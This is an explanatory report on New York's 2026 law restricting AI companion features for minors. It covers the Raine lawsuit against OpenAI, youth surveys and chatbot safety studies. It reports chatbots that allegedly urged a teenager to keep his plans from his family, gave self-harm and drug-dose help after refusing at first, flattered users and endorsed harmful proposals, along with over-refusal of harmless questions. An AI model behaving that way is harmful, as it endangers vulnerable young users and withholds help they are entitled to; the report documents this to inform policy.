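Separate filters that score one message at a time can also miss a danger that is obvious from the whole conversation. Edelson PC says the last photograph Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, despite months of earlier warnings. The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations but did not use that ability to protect him.

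But the flags suggest that fading safety training was only part of the problem. The software flagged many of Adam's messages, 23 of them with scores above 90%. According to the complaint, the flags never stopped a conversation. If so, the system failed to act on its warnings, which better training for the language model alone would not fix.

The complaint also compares two sets of test results. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single questions, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. OpenAI published the second result in August 2025 with GPT-5, its next major model. The second test may also have used harder prompts, so the length of the conversations may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the perfect score on single questions was a poor guide to how the model would behave with a boy who talked to it for hours.

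A study of three chatbots by the research organisation RAND, published on the day of the lawsuit, also did not test extended conversations, though it found that the chatbots regularly refused the most dangerous questions, Fortune (2025) reported. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, told Nolan that the troubling cases involve transcripts hundreds of pages long, which are very hard to reproduce in an experiment. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared OpenAI to a carmaker that won't guarantee its seat belts after 20 kilometres.

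### OpenAI's changes for teenagers

Within weeks of the lawsuit, OpenAI promised changes. It said it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and introduce parental controls within a month. It also planned to make emergency services and trusted contacts easier to reach, and was considering a network of licensed therapists people could contact through ChatGPT. In early September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to the company about Adam's death and another in Connecticut. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," they told it, according to Nolan.

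OpenAI released the parental controls that autumn. Edelson PC calls them cosmetic because parents have to find them and turn them on, and because a teenager could still open an account without a parent's consent. According to the complaint, a Washington Post reporter got around them in minutes. OpenAI later introduced age prediction, software that uses account activity to estimate whether someone is under 18 and applies stricter settings if so. This answers part of the criticism because it does not depend on a parent, but it will sometimes mistake a child for an adult.

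The Raines' main complaint is that OpenAI did not bring back the old rule of refusal. But under that rule, a teenager who confides in a chatbot and reads "I can't answer that" may feel rejected and tell nobody else. A group of clinicians proposed a compromise in an open letter of 17 September 2025. They wrote that when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT should immediately say that it is not human and cannot give the support the person needs, and should direct them to someone they trust or to the 988 crisis line.

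The complaint also criticised OpenAI for keeping GPT-4o available. The company retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Where the case stands

No jury has heard the Raines' claims. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined their lawsuit with 11 others against OpenAI, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). Plaintiffs in seven of the other cases had requested this with OpenAI's support, but the Raines opposed it. Coordination lets one judge manage work that the cases share, such as disputes over OpenAI's internal documents, but it can delay a case that was further along. Murphy put all 12 cases on hold until a judge was assigned to the group.

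Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the proceeding. In August 2026 he appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs and warned them to work together without undue delay, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No trial date or ruling on what caused Adam's death appears to have been made public.

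In mid-October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that also represents the Raines, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted five private complaints that week, in addition to those filed by eight states.

### Sam

The Common Sense Media fact sheet for New York legislators lists a fourth young person, Sam, giving only his first name. He is probably Sam Nelson, a California student who died of an overdose in May 2025. His mother has said that he asked ChatGPT about drugs over many months, and that it refused at first but later advised him on doses and combinations. OpenAI called his death heartbreaking and said it designs its models to refuse or safely handle requests for harmful content.

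Nelson was 19 when he died. If he is the Sam on the list, Common Sense Media included an adult among its examples of harm to children. His case also differs from Adam's because the main complaint is about dangerous information rather than a chatbot that posed as a friend. The cases are similar in that, according to Nelson's mother, ChatGPT refused at first but complied over time.

### From companion apps to ChatGPT

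Adam started using ChatGPT for homework, whereas Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta had talked to invented characters on an app marketed for its lifelike companions. PolitiFact points out that OpenAI did promote GPT-4o as capable of friendly conversation, but people could start using it without wanting an artificial friend.

Common Sense Media made this part of its case for the bill, arguing in a fact sheet that general-purpose chatbots can do the same kinds of harm as companion apps and that more young people use them. It added that children who first use a chatbot for schoolwork and later turn to personal matters are more likely to take its replies as advice from a trusted friend. Adam's chats moved from schoolwork to personal matters in about three months.

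ChatGPT also had far more users than Character.AI. Lawyers for the other plaintiffs cited OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025, the month the Raines sued, in their request for coordination at the San Francisco Superior Court. A law limited to products sold as companions would not have covered any of these users.

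## What surveys and tests show about the risk to young users

The lawsuits describe a few young people in detail, but they cannot show how many others have had similar conversations or been harmed. The governor's office cited a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion and 52% did so at least a few times a month, but there is no comparably solid figure for how many have been harmed.

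### The survey behind the 72%

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports the results of a survey for Common Sense Media. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, questioned 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 between 30 April and 14 May 2025. It drew 719 from a panel of randomly selected households and 341 from a commercial panel of volunteers, then weighted the answers to match the country's teenagers. The margin of error is 4.2 percentage points. The answers were almost 18 months old when Hochul signed the law, and Character.AI had since closed its open-ended chats to minors.

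NORC asked the teenagers, "How often do you interact with AI companions?" It first defined these as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", built for conversations that feel personal. It gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, but the definition also included ChatGPT or Claude if a teenager used them as companions. It excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that only answer questions.

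That distinction is a subtle one for a 13-year-old. Robb and Mann concede that some teenagers may have counted ordinary use of ChatGPT as use of AI companions, which would inflate the results. Robb raised the same doubt with Klein (2025), in *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, though he thought the true number was probably still large. Another survey result supports his suspicion, since 46% of the teenagers said they saw AI companions as a tool or program, which is close to what the survey's definition excluded.

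The 72% also includes anyone who had tried a companion once. Only 13% of the teenagers used one daily, 9% had one as a friend or best friend, and 8% used one for romantic or flirtatious conversation. These smaller figures, which still amount to well over a million young Americans, are a better guide to how many teenagers have the kind of relationship that Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta had, and that the 2026 law forbids chatbots to offer.

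The survey has little data on harm. Of the teenagers who had used companions, 34% had felt uncomfortable with something one said or did, mostly once or twice, but NORC did not ask which product it was or what it had said. Robb and Mann argue that with so many users, even a small percentage who come to harm would be a large number of children. That is correct, but their survey did not measure the percentage.

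Common Sense Media found that 80% of teenagers who used AI companions spent more time with friends than with the chatbot, and 6% spent less. These findings are less alarming than the remarks of the organization's James Steyer, who spoke of a generation replacing human contact when the group announced the results in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025).

### Who turns to a chatbot when distressed

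In November 2025, RAND surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% had used a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. RAND estimates that this is about 8.2 million people. Nearly the same share had received counselling from a professional. Of those who had used chatbots this way, 63% had told nobody.

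The 19.2% would include someone in a bad mood before an exam, so it is not an estimate of young people in crisis. It isn't an estimate for minors either, because the survey included 18- to 21-year-olds, who used chatbots for advice more than the younger group did.

RAND also reports a rise from 13.1% a year earlier, but the real increase may be smaller. RAND drew the two samples from different panels, and the wording of the question seems to have changed. Brown University School of Public Health (2025), whose researchers worked on the earlier survey, says that survey asked about people who felt "sad, angry or nervous", without "stressed". Still, the change of wording is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

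By the time of the signing, Common Sense Media had newer data from *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), for which the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Only 5% of all the children said they would talk to a chatbot first about such things, but 16% of the least happy children did. A bad answer would therefore matter most for the children who are most likely to confide in a chatbot. Among those who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support.

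A third survey, by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, came out three weeks after Hochul signed the law. Gallup questioned 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between 28 May and 21 August 2026, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), a report on Fingerlakes1.com. It used non-random online samples in 14 of the countries. The Pinterest Impact Fund supported the work. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice, and those who used it as a friend were lonelier.

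Gallup also found that young people who felt safe at home, had comfortable family finances and got on well with a caregiver rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a 10-point scale than those for whom the opposite was true. Of the online activities Gallup measured, only scrolling through short videos was linked to lower ratings after the researchers accounted for other factors.

### How chatbots answer teenagers in a crisis

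Researchers can pose as children to test a chatbot's replies without putting a child at risk. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 25 popular chatbots this way, 15 of them companions and 10 general-purpose. Brewster posed as a teenager in three situations, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use, and sent every chatbot the same prepared messages. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced each one.

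| Share of conversations in which the chatbot | AI companions | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| replied appropriately | 22% | 83% |
| recognised that the teenager needed more help | 40% | 90% |
| referred the teenager to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |
| got the top rating for empathy | 42% | 93% |

The gap is too large to be an accident of the small sample. The products sold for their warmth did worse on empathy. Only nine of the 25 had any standard age check, even counting a box for the user's date of birth.

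A smaller simulation from the same year, *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, had a similar result. The researcher gave ten chatbots, eight acting as therapists and two as companions, six harmful proposals from fictional troubled teenagers. Together, the ten chatbots endorsed the proposals almost a third of the time, and the two companions did so more than half the time. All ten responded when a teenager openly mentioned suicide or violence, but three missed a depressed girl's veiled statement that she wanted to die, and they supported her plan.

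Neither test shows that general-purpose chatbots are safe. Brewster and colleagues held one scripted conversation per situation with each chatbot, but Adam Raine talked to ChatGPT for months, and OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) reviewed this research in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* for Crisis Text Line, a charity that offers counselling by text message. They found that most studies send a chatbot a single message written by an adult researcher. Teenagers tend to hint at a crisis and reveal it gradually over many messages, and chatbots do worst in conversations like these. In one study that used longer conversations, unsafe replies became more common as the conversation went on.

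Chatbots have improved since these tests. Zuromski and colleagues report that newer models handle open statements about suicide much better than older ones did, and that the latest models get nearly perfect scores on existing benchmarks, so those benchmarks can't distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Models still have trouble with hints spread over several messages. In a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, researchers posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm and got harmful content 44% of the time.

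Most of these studies also count a referral to a crisis line as a success, which is a low standard. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None had called the line that the chatbot recommended, and some had found the referral upsetting.

### Attempts to count the harm

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of the research, describes a survey that asked 3,466 American adolescents directly about harm from chatbots. The review reports that 47.1% had experienced at least one harm by their own account, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts.

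If the 14.7% figure were accurate, millions of teenagers would have had such a conversation. That is hard to reconcile with the March 2026 Common Sense Media survey, in which only 17% of the children who used chatbots had ever seen one produce anything that "wasn't OK" or was unsuitable for their age. The two surveys covered different ages and asked different questions, but encouragement to self-harm should be a small part of what children find unsuitable. In surveys of teenagers, a few careless or joking answers can also greatly inflate the reported rate of a rare experience. The 14.7% figure is a reason to investigate further, but basing a law on it would be unwise.

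In October 2025, OpenAI estimated from its own records that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be about a million people a week, based on the 700 million weekly users OpenAI reported that August. The estimate covers users of all ages and does not measure whether the conversations helped or harmed them.

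### Why cause is hard to establish

In the March 2026 survey, 54% of the children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who rarely or never used it. Common Sense Media says it cannot tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first, and Gallup's researchers acknowledge the same limit in their own results. A survey that questions people only once cannot show whether distressed teenagers seek out chatbots, chatbots make teenagers more distressed, or something else, such as trouble at home, leads to both.

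Studies that follow people over time can at least show which came first. The review of adolescent mental health cites a large one in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, partly because unhappy people used it for company and escape. In a youth study that KEYT reported, feeling like a burden to others predicted dependent use, while loneliness and number of friends barely did. Both findings are consistent with distress coming before dependence.

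There is also some evidence that chatbot use can make people feel worse. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) sums up the study's answer to whether a chatbot makes people less lonely as "a pretty clear no". But loneliness is very different from suicide, and the participants were not teenagers. It is also possible that an unhappy child turns to a chatbot and then gets worse because of it, which is roughly what the families allege.

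Suicide is even harder to study because it is rare, so researchers would have to follow a very large group of teenagers to observe enough cases. No ethics board would let them assign suicidal children to a chatbot that might encourage suicide, and the chatbot companies hold the records of users' conversations. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young users to see how chatbots affected their suicide risk or willingness to seek help.

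Lawsuits don't fill this gap, because the cases that reach court aren't representative. Well over a thousand American teenagers die by suicide every year. Since most teenagers now use chatbots, many of those who die will have used one, even if it had no effect on them. Families sue when they find disturbing conversations, and lawyers choose the strongest cases. A parent whose child calmed down after talking to a chatbot has no reason to sue and probably never hears about it. Lawsuits can also miss harm, because some parents never see the messages. RAND's finding that most young people tell nobody suggests this is common.

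The individual cases still have value as evidence. A transcript can show that a chatbot discouraged a boy from letting his family find out, and a company can fix that fault without knowing how many other children it affected.

### Young people who are helped

In RAND's survey, 92% of those who had asked a chatbot for advice found the advice somewhat or very helpful. RAND warns that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users more than the quality of the advice. Robb and Mann found that 39% of the teenagers who used companions had applied social skills they practised with them to real life, most often starting a conversation. Some valued a listener that was always available (17%) or did not judge them (14%).

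Like much of the evidence of harm, this evidence is limited because it relies on what young people report about themselves. But it would be inconsistent to accept their reports of discomfort and dismiss their reports of feeling better. Too much caution also has a downside. Zuromski and colleagues cite research in which many chatbots refused to answer even harmless factual questions about suicide, which could turn away a teenager who is worried about a friend.

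Some young people use chatbots in addition to professional care. In RAND's survey, those who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months were more likely than others to ask a chatbot for advice.

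## How the cases shaped the bill before it passed, January to June 2026

The children's deaths gave the bill's sponsors their main public argument, and by May the sponsors were telling Adam Raine's story in particular. The deaths had much less to do with how the text changed. The Senate published three versions of the bill between January and June. The most important amendment removed a provision that would have let injured people sue, which a business lobby had opposed. It came the day before Adam's mother visited the Senate.

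### The 2025 law and its limits

The legislature passed the 2025 law as part of the state budget on 8 May 2025. WSKG (2025) reported that Hochul had worked with lawmakers to include it, and her spokesperson later said she had first proposed the rules. Parts of the law came from two bills that Senator Kristen Gonzalez, a Democrat, had introduced in the 2024 session. *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*, an announcement on the New York State Senate's website, mentions "recent news stories" about the "deeply troubling consequences" of companion chatbots but names none of them. The stories probably covered Sewell Setzer's death, because his mother's lawsuit had been in the news since October 2024. The Raines and Juliana Peralta's parents did not sue until after the budget had passed.

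Hochul's open letter to AI companies in November 2025, when the law took effect, was also about young people in general. She wrote that those who turned to AI for friendship without adequate safety standards risked "poor social development and dire outcomes", according to WSHU. Attorney General Letitia James, who enforces the law, spoke of heartbreaking stories of chatbots encouraging people to hurt or kill themselves. The law requires companies to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human, and fines under it help pay for suicide prevention.

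Supporters of a second law wanted to cover more products than the 2025 law, which applies to systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026) summarises the definition as keeping data from earlier conversations, asking unsolicited questions about emotions and carrying on a personal dialogue. The Raines describe ChatGPT behaving much like this, but OpenAI could argue that it had designed a general tool. Common Sense Media wanted general-purpose chatbots covered regardless.

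The 2025 law also imposes only modest duties. By either side's count, ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis lines or other help dozens of times before he died, so a duty to make referrals would have added little in his case. Gonzalez's new bill instead prohibited, with minors, some of the behaviors that define a companion in the 2025 law, such as remembering personal matters and asking about feelings.

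### "Tragic outcomes"

Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate Committee on Internet and Technology, introduced S9051 on 27 January 2026, less than three weeks after Character.AI and Google disclosed their settlements with the families. She had developed the bill with James's office and Common Sense Media. Her announcement two days later, the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* (2026), said the bill would protect children from the risks of AI companions, "which have led to tragic outcomes". Hochul used a similar and equally unspecific phrase, "too many tragic incidents", nine months later.

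The supporters quoted in the announcement did not name a case either. James wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that chatbots were exposing too many children to inappropriate and dangerous content. Steyer, of Common Sense Media, said research showed nobody under 18 should use unsafe AI companions. The New York conference of the NAACP, however, called chatbots potentially powerful aids to learning, and the National Alliance on Mental Illness said some AI tools can help when people use them responsibly.

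The sponsors came closer to identifying the incidents when Gonzalez's committee approved the bill on 25 February. The New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026) cited the January settlements and said that minors had used the chatbots in "seemingly dangerous, and in some instances fatal, ways". The fatal instances must include Sewell's and Juliana's deaths, although the release does not name them. It also presents the bill as a product of current research on AI companions. The two explanations are compatible, but neither links any particular clause to a child's case.

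Assemblymember Alex Bores, also a Democrat, introduced the Assembly version, A10379, on 3 March. By 19 May, Common Sense Media was giving legislators the fact sheet that names Sewell, Adam, Juliana and Sam. The group also directed legislators' staff to seven further lawsuits against OpenAI and to a newspaper article by Steyer and James. The fact sheet wrongly gives the bill's maximum penalty as $5,000 per violation, when it was $25,000 in every print of the bill.

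### The right to sue

The first print, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), let the attorney general sue companies. It also gave a private right of action, meaning a right to sue, to "any individual who suffers injury" because a chatbot operator had broken the law. An injured person could have sought compensation, punitive damages, the company's profits from the violation and legal fees. The text did not mention the relatives of someone who had died, so a court might have had to decide whether parents could sue under it.

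The same section of the January print contained a rule about causation, the hardest thing to prove in all of these cases. A family would have had to prove only that the chatbot encouraged self-harm and that the user then harmed themselves. The court would then have presumed that the chatbot "caused or contributed to the injury" unless the company produced evidence that it hadn't.

Such a presumption can decide a case when nobody can confidently establish the cause. OpenAI's main answer to the Raines is that Adam had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT. Under the January version of the bill, a company making that argument in a New York case would have had to prove it, and an earlier illness alone might not have been enough. The rule would have helped some families much more than others. Juliana's parents accuse Hero of comforting her and failing to get help, not of encouraging her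 to die, so the presumption would not have applied to their main complaint.

The bill kept these provisions for 15 weeks. The New York State Assembly's *A. 10379--A* (2026), the revised Assembly version of 23 March, still contained them, as did the text that the Senate Finance Committee approved in late April. FastDemocracy's *Prohibits artificial intelligence companions from using features which are considered unsafe* (2026) records that the Senate committees approved the bill by 7 to 0 and 20 to 0, with Republicans among those in favour, so opposition among senators does not obviously explain what happened next.

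On Saturday 9 May, the Business Council of New York State sent out its memo against the bill. Among many other objections, it said that private lawsuits would attract lawyers looking for settlements and expose small education companies and non-profits to costs that nobody could estimate. It also objected that the presumption shifted the burden of proof to the defendant, and asked legislators to leave enforcement to the attorney general. On Monday 11 May, both houses published amended versions that left enforcement to the attorney general. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--A* (2026) contains neither the right to sue nor the presumption, and the New York State Assembly's *A. 10379--B* (2026) matches it.

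The memo probably did not cause the change by itself, because legislators are unlikely to have rewritten the bill over a weekend. Lobbyists often make their points in meetings long before they put them in a memo, and legislators may also have wanted a text that Hochul would sign. But the amendment gave the Business Council what it had asked for on enforcement, and the sponsors gave no other reason in their announcements. In January, Gonzalez had listed lawsuits by affected users as a feature of the bill. Her office's 15 May release calls the bill S9051A but does not mention that it no longer provided for these lawsuits.

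There is a reasonable case for making the attorney general the only enforcer. Many of the bill's terms, such as "flattery" and "emotional appeals", are vague, and one office can interpret them more consistently than dozens of courts hearing private claims. The attorney general can also act before anyone is hurt. But the office has limited staff and may prefer to negotiate with a large company. Private lawsuits, especially those by Garcia and the Raines, had also produced most of what legislators knew about the conversations.

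Families in New York can still sue under the general law on negligence and defective products, as Garcia and the Raines did elsewhere, because nothing in the final text prevents it. A court might treat a breach of the new law as evidence of negligence, but families would have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm without relying on the presumption.

### Maria Raine at the Senate

Maria Raine came to the Senate on 12 May, the day after the new prints. Gonzalez introduced her as a therapist, a mother and the founder of the Adam Raine Foundation, according to the official transcript, the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2026). Gonzalez said Raine had worked on the bill with Gonzalez's office, the attorney general and Common Sense Media. Raine did not speak in this part of the session. Gonzalez told the story for her, and the senators gave Raine a standing ovation.

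Gonzalez described a boy who joked a lot, loved his family, got top marks and was thinking about a career in medicine. She told the senators that he first asked ChatGPT about Spanish grammar and later confided in it, and she read out some of its messages, including the one about his brother. She said that what began as a homework tool "ended in coaching and encouraging Adam to take his own life", and that his chat history showed his death was preventable.

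Gonzalez presented the family's allegations as established facts. She did not mention that OpenAI denies causing Adam's death, or that ChatGPT had repeatedly referred him to crisis lines. Her figures on the chats were more careful than some press reports. For mentions of suicide, she used the six-to-one ratio in the family's complaint, not the inflated one that Fortune printed. But she misstated a figure about teenagers in general, saying that one in three "prefer interactions with a bot over a peer". According to the Common Sense Media fact sheet, one in three find such conversations as satisfying as those with friends.

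Supporters of the bill kept using the word "coaching". Three days later, Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media spoke of a chatbot that had "coached her teen son to suicide", in the New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymembers Steve Otis and Michaelle Solages* (2026). Common Sense Media used the word again when it thanked Maria Raine after the bill passed. Hochul also spoke of children being "coached" when she signed the law in October. She may have arrived at the word independently, but supporters had used it to describe Adam's death since the spring, which makes it a little more likely that he was the boy in her letter.

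Gonzalez also gave Maria Raine a proclamation in honour of her work. Raine was visiting for a lobbying day organised by Common Sense Media and the National Association of Social Workers, and she and the two groups met legislators to discuss S9051-A and a separate bill to ban chatbots from mental health care. Raine's family was suing OpenAI, but an amendment had just removed the right to sue from the version of S9051 she was promoting. Neither the transcript nor the release about her visit includes her opinion of that amendment. She may have regarded the bans as more important. The bill could not have affected her family's case anyway, because it applied only to conduct at least partly in New York.

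### The three prints compared

The amendments of 11 May and 1 June changed much more than enforcement. The New York State Assembly's *A10379 Summary* lists the final Senate print, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), as identical to A10379-C. The Assembly's letter is one ahead of the Senate's because its bill went through one more print.

| Provision | S9051, 27 January | S9051-A, 11 May | S9051-B, 1 June |
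|---|---|---|---|
| Who can go to court | Injured people and the attorney general | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Presumption about self-harm that a chatbot encouraged | Included | Removed | Absent |
| Chatbot calls itself "I" or "me" | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Flattery | Banned if it comes before the user's safety | Banned | Banned |
| Chatbot poses as a character | Banned for any real or fictional character | Banned if the character is human, alive or has human emotions | As in May |
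| Deceiving minors about being a machine | No separate ban | Banned | Banned |
| Luring the user into sexual exchanges | Banned | No separate ban | No separate ban |
| Promoting substantial physical harm to others | Banned | Banned | Removed |
| Age checks | At least one method | At least one method | More than one method, and a user's word cannot prove adulthood |
| Research and technical-assistance tools | Covered | Covered | Exempt if they cannot discuss anything else |
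| Start date | 180 days after becoming law | 180 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The provisions that most resemble the children's conversations are missing from the table because they hardly changed. From January onward, the bill prohibited chatbots from promoting or facilitating suicide and self-harm. It also prohibited them from encouraging minors to keep the conversations secret, withdraw from other people, or avoid seeking help from professionals or "appropriate adults". That clause reads almost like a description of the exchange in which ChatGPT allegedly asked Adam not to leave something where his family might find it. Juliana's parents make a similar complaint about Hero. Both lawsuits had been public for months when Gonzalez introduced the bill, so the drafters could have had them in mind. The sponsors do not say so in their announcements, and research on AI companions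 alone might have led a drafter to write the same clause. If the cases influenced the wording, they probably did so before January.

### Changes that match objections

The ban on "I", "my" and "me" is the clearest example apart from the right to sue. It was meant to make chatbots harder to mistake for people, but it applied to every chatbot the bill covered. The Business Council pointed out that a shopping assistant could not have told a teenager "I found three options for you". The objection was a good one, because almost any chatbot would have broken the law in its first reply. The May print drops the ban and instead prohibits outputs that deceive minors about the chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". A definition in the same print extends the protection to "credulous and unthinking minors", so a company could not argue that a sensible teenager would not have been deceived.

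The Business Council also objected to five other provisions, all of which are in the final law: the bans on personal opinions, on unprompted questions about emotions and on using personal information after 12 hours; the clause on maximising engagement; and the attorney general's power to add further features by regulation. Legislators also rejected its request for a period in which companies could correct violations before facing penalties.

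The council also complained that the bill would make model developers liable for products they did not control. S9051-B removed developers from the definition of "responsible party", but this apparent concession made almost no difference. The first print used the term only to say whom an injured person could sue, so the definition had no function once legislators had removed the right to sue. It remains in the final law, but no other provision refers to it.

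Two changes on 1 June partly addressed the council's concerns. The council had said that the term "advanced chatbot" was inconsistent with the 2025 law, and S9051-B replaced it with "covered AI companion". The definition is as broad as before, though the new name sounds narrower. The council had also asked for an exemption for educational tools. S9051-B exempts narrow research and technical-assistance tools but does not mention education.

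A second lobby group, the technology and communications trade association CCIA (2026), sent its letter on 4 June, the day of the Senate vote, too late to affect the text. The letter quotes wording that legislators had replaced more than three weeks earlier, including the phrase about putting flattery ahead of the user's safety. Some of its criticism still applied. For example, CCIA noted that a ban on encouraging users to isolate themselves could cover basic public health advice, and the final law has no exception for a chatbot that tells a child with an infectious illness to stay at home.

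CCIA also wanted the bill to protect only children under 13, the age limit in the federal law on children's online privacy. It argued that a 16-year-old doing research for school uses the internet differently from a seven-year-old playing games. That is true, but a law with that limit would not have covered any of the children whose deaths had prompted the campaign. Juliana was 13, Sewell was 14 and Adam was 16. Both groups also asked legislators to wait until New York had some experience with the 2025 law, then about six months old. They were right that evidence was lacking, since nobody had yet measured that law's effects. But even if the 2025 law worked well, it would still have allowed chatbots to act as friends to minors, which the sponsors wanted to stop.

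### Changes without a documented reason

Neither lobby's published objections explain why the flattery ban became wider. The January version would have required the attorney general to show that a chatbot had put flattery ahead of a user's safety, so praising a child's poem too warmly would not have broken the rule. The May version bans "flattery or sycophancy with the user" without defining either word. It is easier to enforce because nobody has to weigh flattery against safety, but it also covers much more harmless conversation.

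The Raines' lawsuit may have influenced the change, since sycophancy is one of its main complaints about GPT-4o. The day after the change, Gonzalez told the Senate about Stanford research that found chatbots overly agreeable when giving personal advice, even when users described harmful or illegal behaviour. She did not connect the study to the amendment, though the connection is plausible. It is the closest thing to a link between Adam's case and a change in the text.

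The May print also narrowed the rule on characters, which mattered most for Character.AI. The January print would have stopped a chatbot from presenting itself to a minor as any character at all. The later prints forbid this only if the character is human, alive or feels human emotions. The two characters Sewell confided in would still be banned, but a role-play app has more room for, say, a robot without feelings. The May print also dropped the separate ban on luring users into sexual exchanges, although sexual role-play is central to the complaints by Sewell's mother and the New York family. Legislators may have thought the remaining general ban on sexually explicit material made that clause unnecessary, but it does not clearly cover the suggestive conversation that comes first.

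The most puzzling amendment, on 1 June, removed "substantial physical harm to others" from the bill. Neither the Business Council nor CCIA had asked for this in writing. The cases gave legislators a reason to keep the clause, because two Texas families had accused Character.AI's chatbots of encouraging violence as well as self-harm. On 12 May, Gonzalez had named school shootings as one result of leaving AI companies alone, and a week later Common Sense Media's fact sheet still listed physical harm to others among the things the bill would prevent. Legislators may have decided that the phrase was too broad for a law about companionship and self-harm, since it could raise questions about a chatbot that discusses a war or a boxing match with a teenager. But they could have narrowed the phrase, and without it the law has no general ban on encouraging a minor to hurt someone else.

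The age checks became stricter despite the Business Council's warning that checking everyone's age would force companies to collect sensitive data about adults. S9051-B requires a choice of methods, at least one of which must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. It also requires the method to reasonably guard against users getting around it. Steyer had asked for "strong, privacy-protective age assurance" in January, so Common Sense Media probably influenced this amendment more than any one death did.

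The fixed start date turned out to matter because Hochul did not sign the bill until 28 October. Under the earlier prints, the law would have taken effect 180 days after she signed it, in late April 2027. If she had signed it immediately, it would have taken effect in early December 2026.

### The votes and the Assembly debate

The Senate passed S9051-B by 60 votes to none on 4 June, its last scheduled day of the session. The New York State Senate's *The Stenographic Record* (2026) shows that the secretary read the title and the start date, called the roll and announced the result, and that no senator spoke on the bill. Senators explained their votes on several other bills that afternoon. April Baskin supported a bill on mental health care in jails by telling the story of India Cummings, who had died in the custody of the Erie County sheriff. Senators had already heard Adam's story in the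 chamber three weeks earlier.

General enthusiasm for regulating AI does not fully explain the unanimous vote. On the same day, the Senate voted 38 to 22 for a bill that would make larger employers report how AI had affected jobs. Senator George Borrello, a Republican who had supported the chatbot bill in committee, called the jobs bill onerous and said New York was already driving away enough business. Companies made similar complaints about the cost and vagueness of the chatbot bill, but no senator voted against it. Child safety has wide support in both parties, and dropping the right to sue had removed one of the main objections to the bill. The deaths probably made voting against it harder to defend, although senators did not give their reasons.

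The Assembly also passed the bill unanimously, on Friday 5 June. Its sponsor there, Bores, did speak about Adam, telling members they had to regulate chatbots to prevent deaths like his, Bloomberg Government reported. He said legislators could not "look New York parents in the eyes any longer" and tell them their children's safety was not being taken seriously. Bores was running for Congress at the time and had made AI regulation one of his main causes.

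Citizen Portal's *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill, restricting certain chatbot features for minors* (2026) is a fuller account of the debate, but it is an AI-written summary and not very reliable. It misspells the sponsor's name as "Boris" and describes the law as taking effect immediately. According to the summary, Bores said the case of a 16-year-old had inspired the measure. That would be the most direct statement by a sponsor that one death led to the bill. It goes further than Bloomberg Government's report and the January announcement, in which Gonzalez credited research and unnamed "tragic outcomes". Bores may have meant that Adam's death inspired him to take up the bill in the Assembly. This is more plausible than the death being the only source of a text Gonzalez had developed with two other offices.

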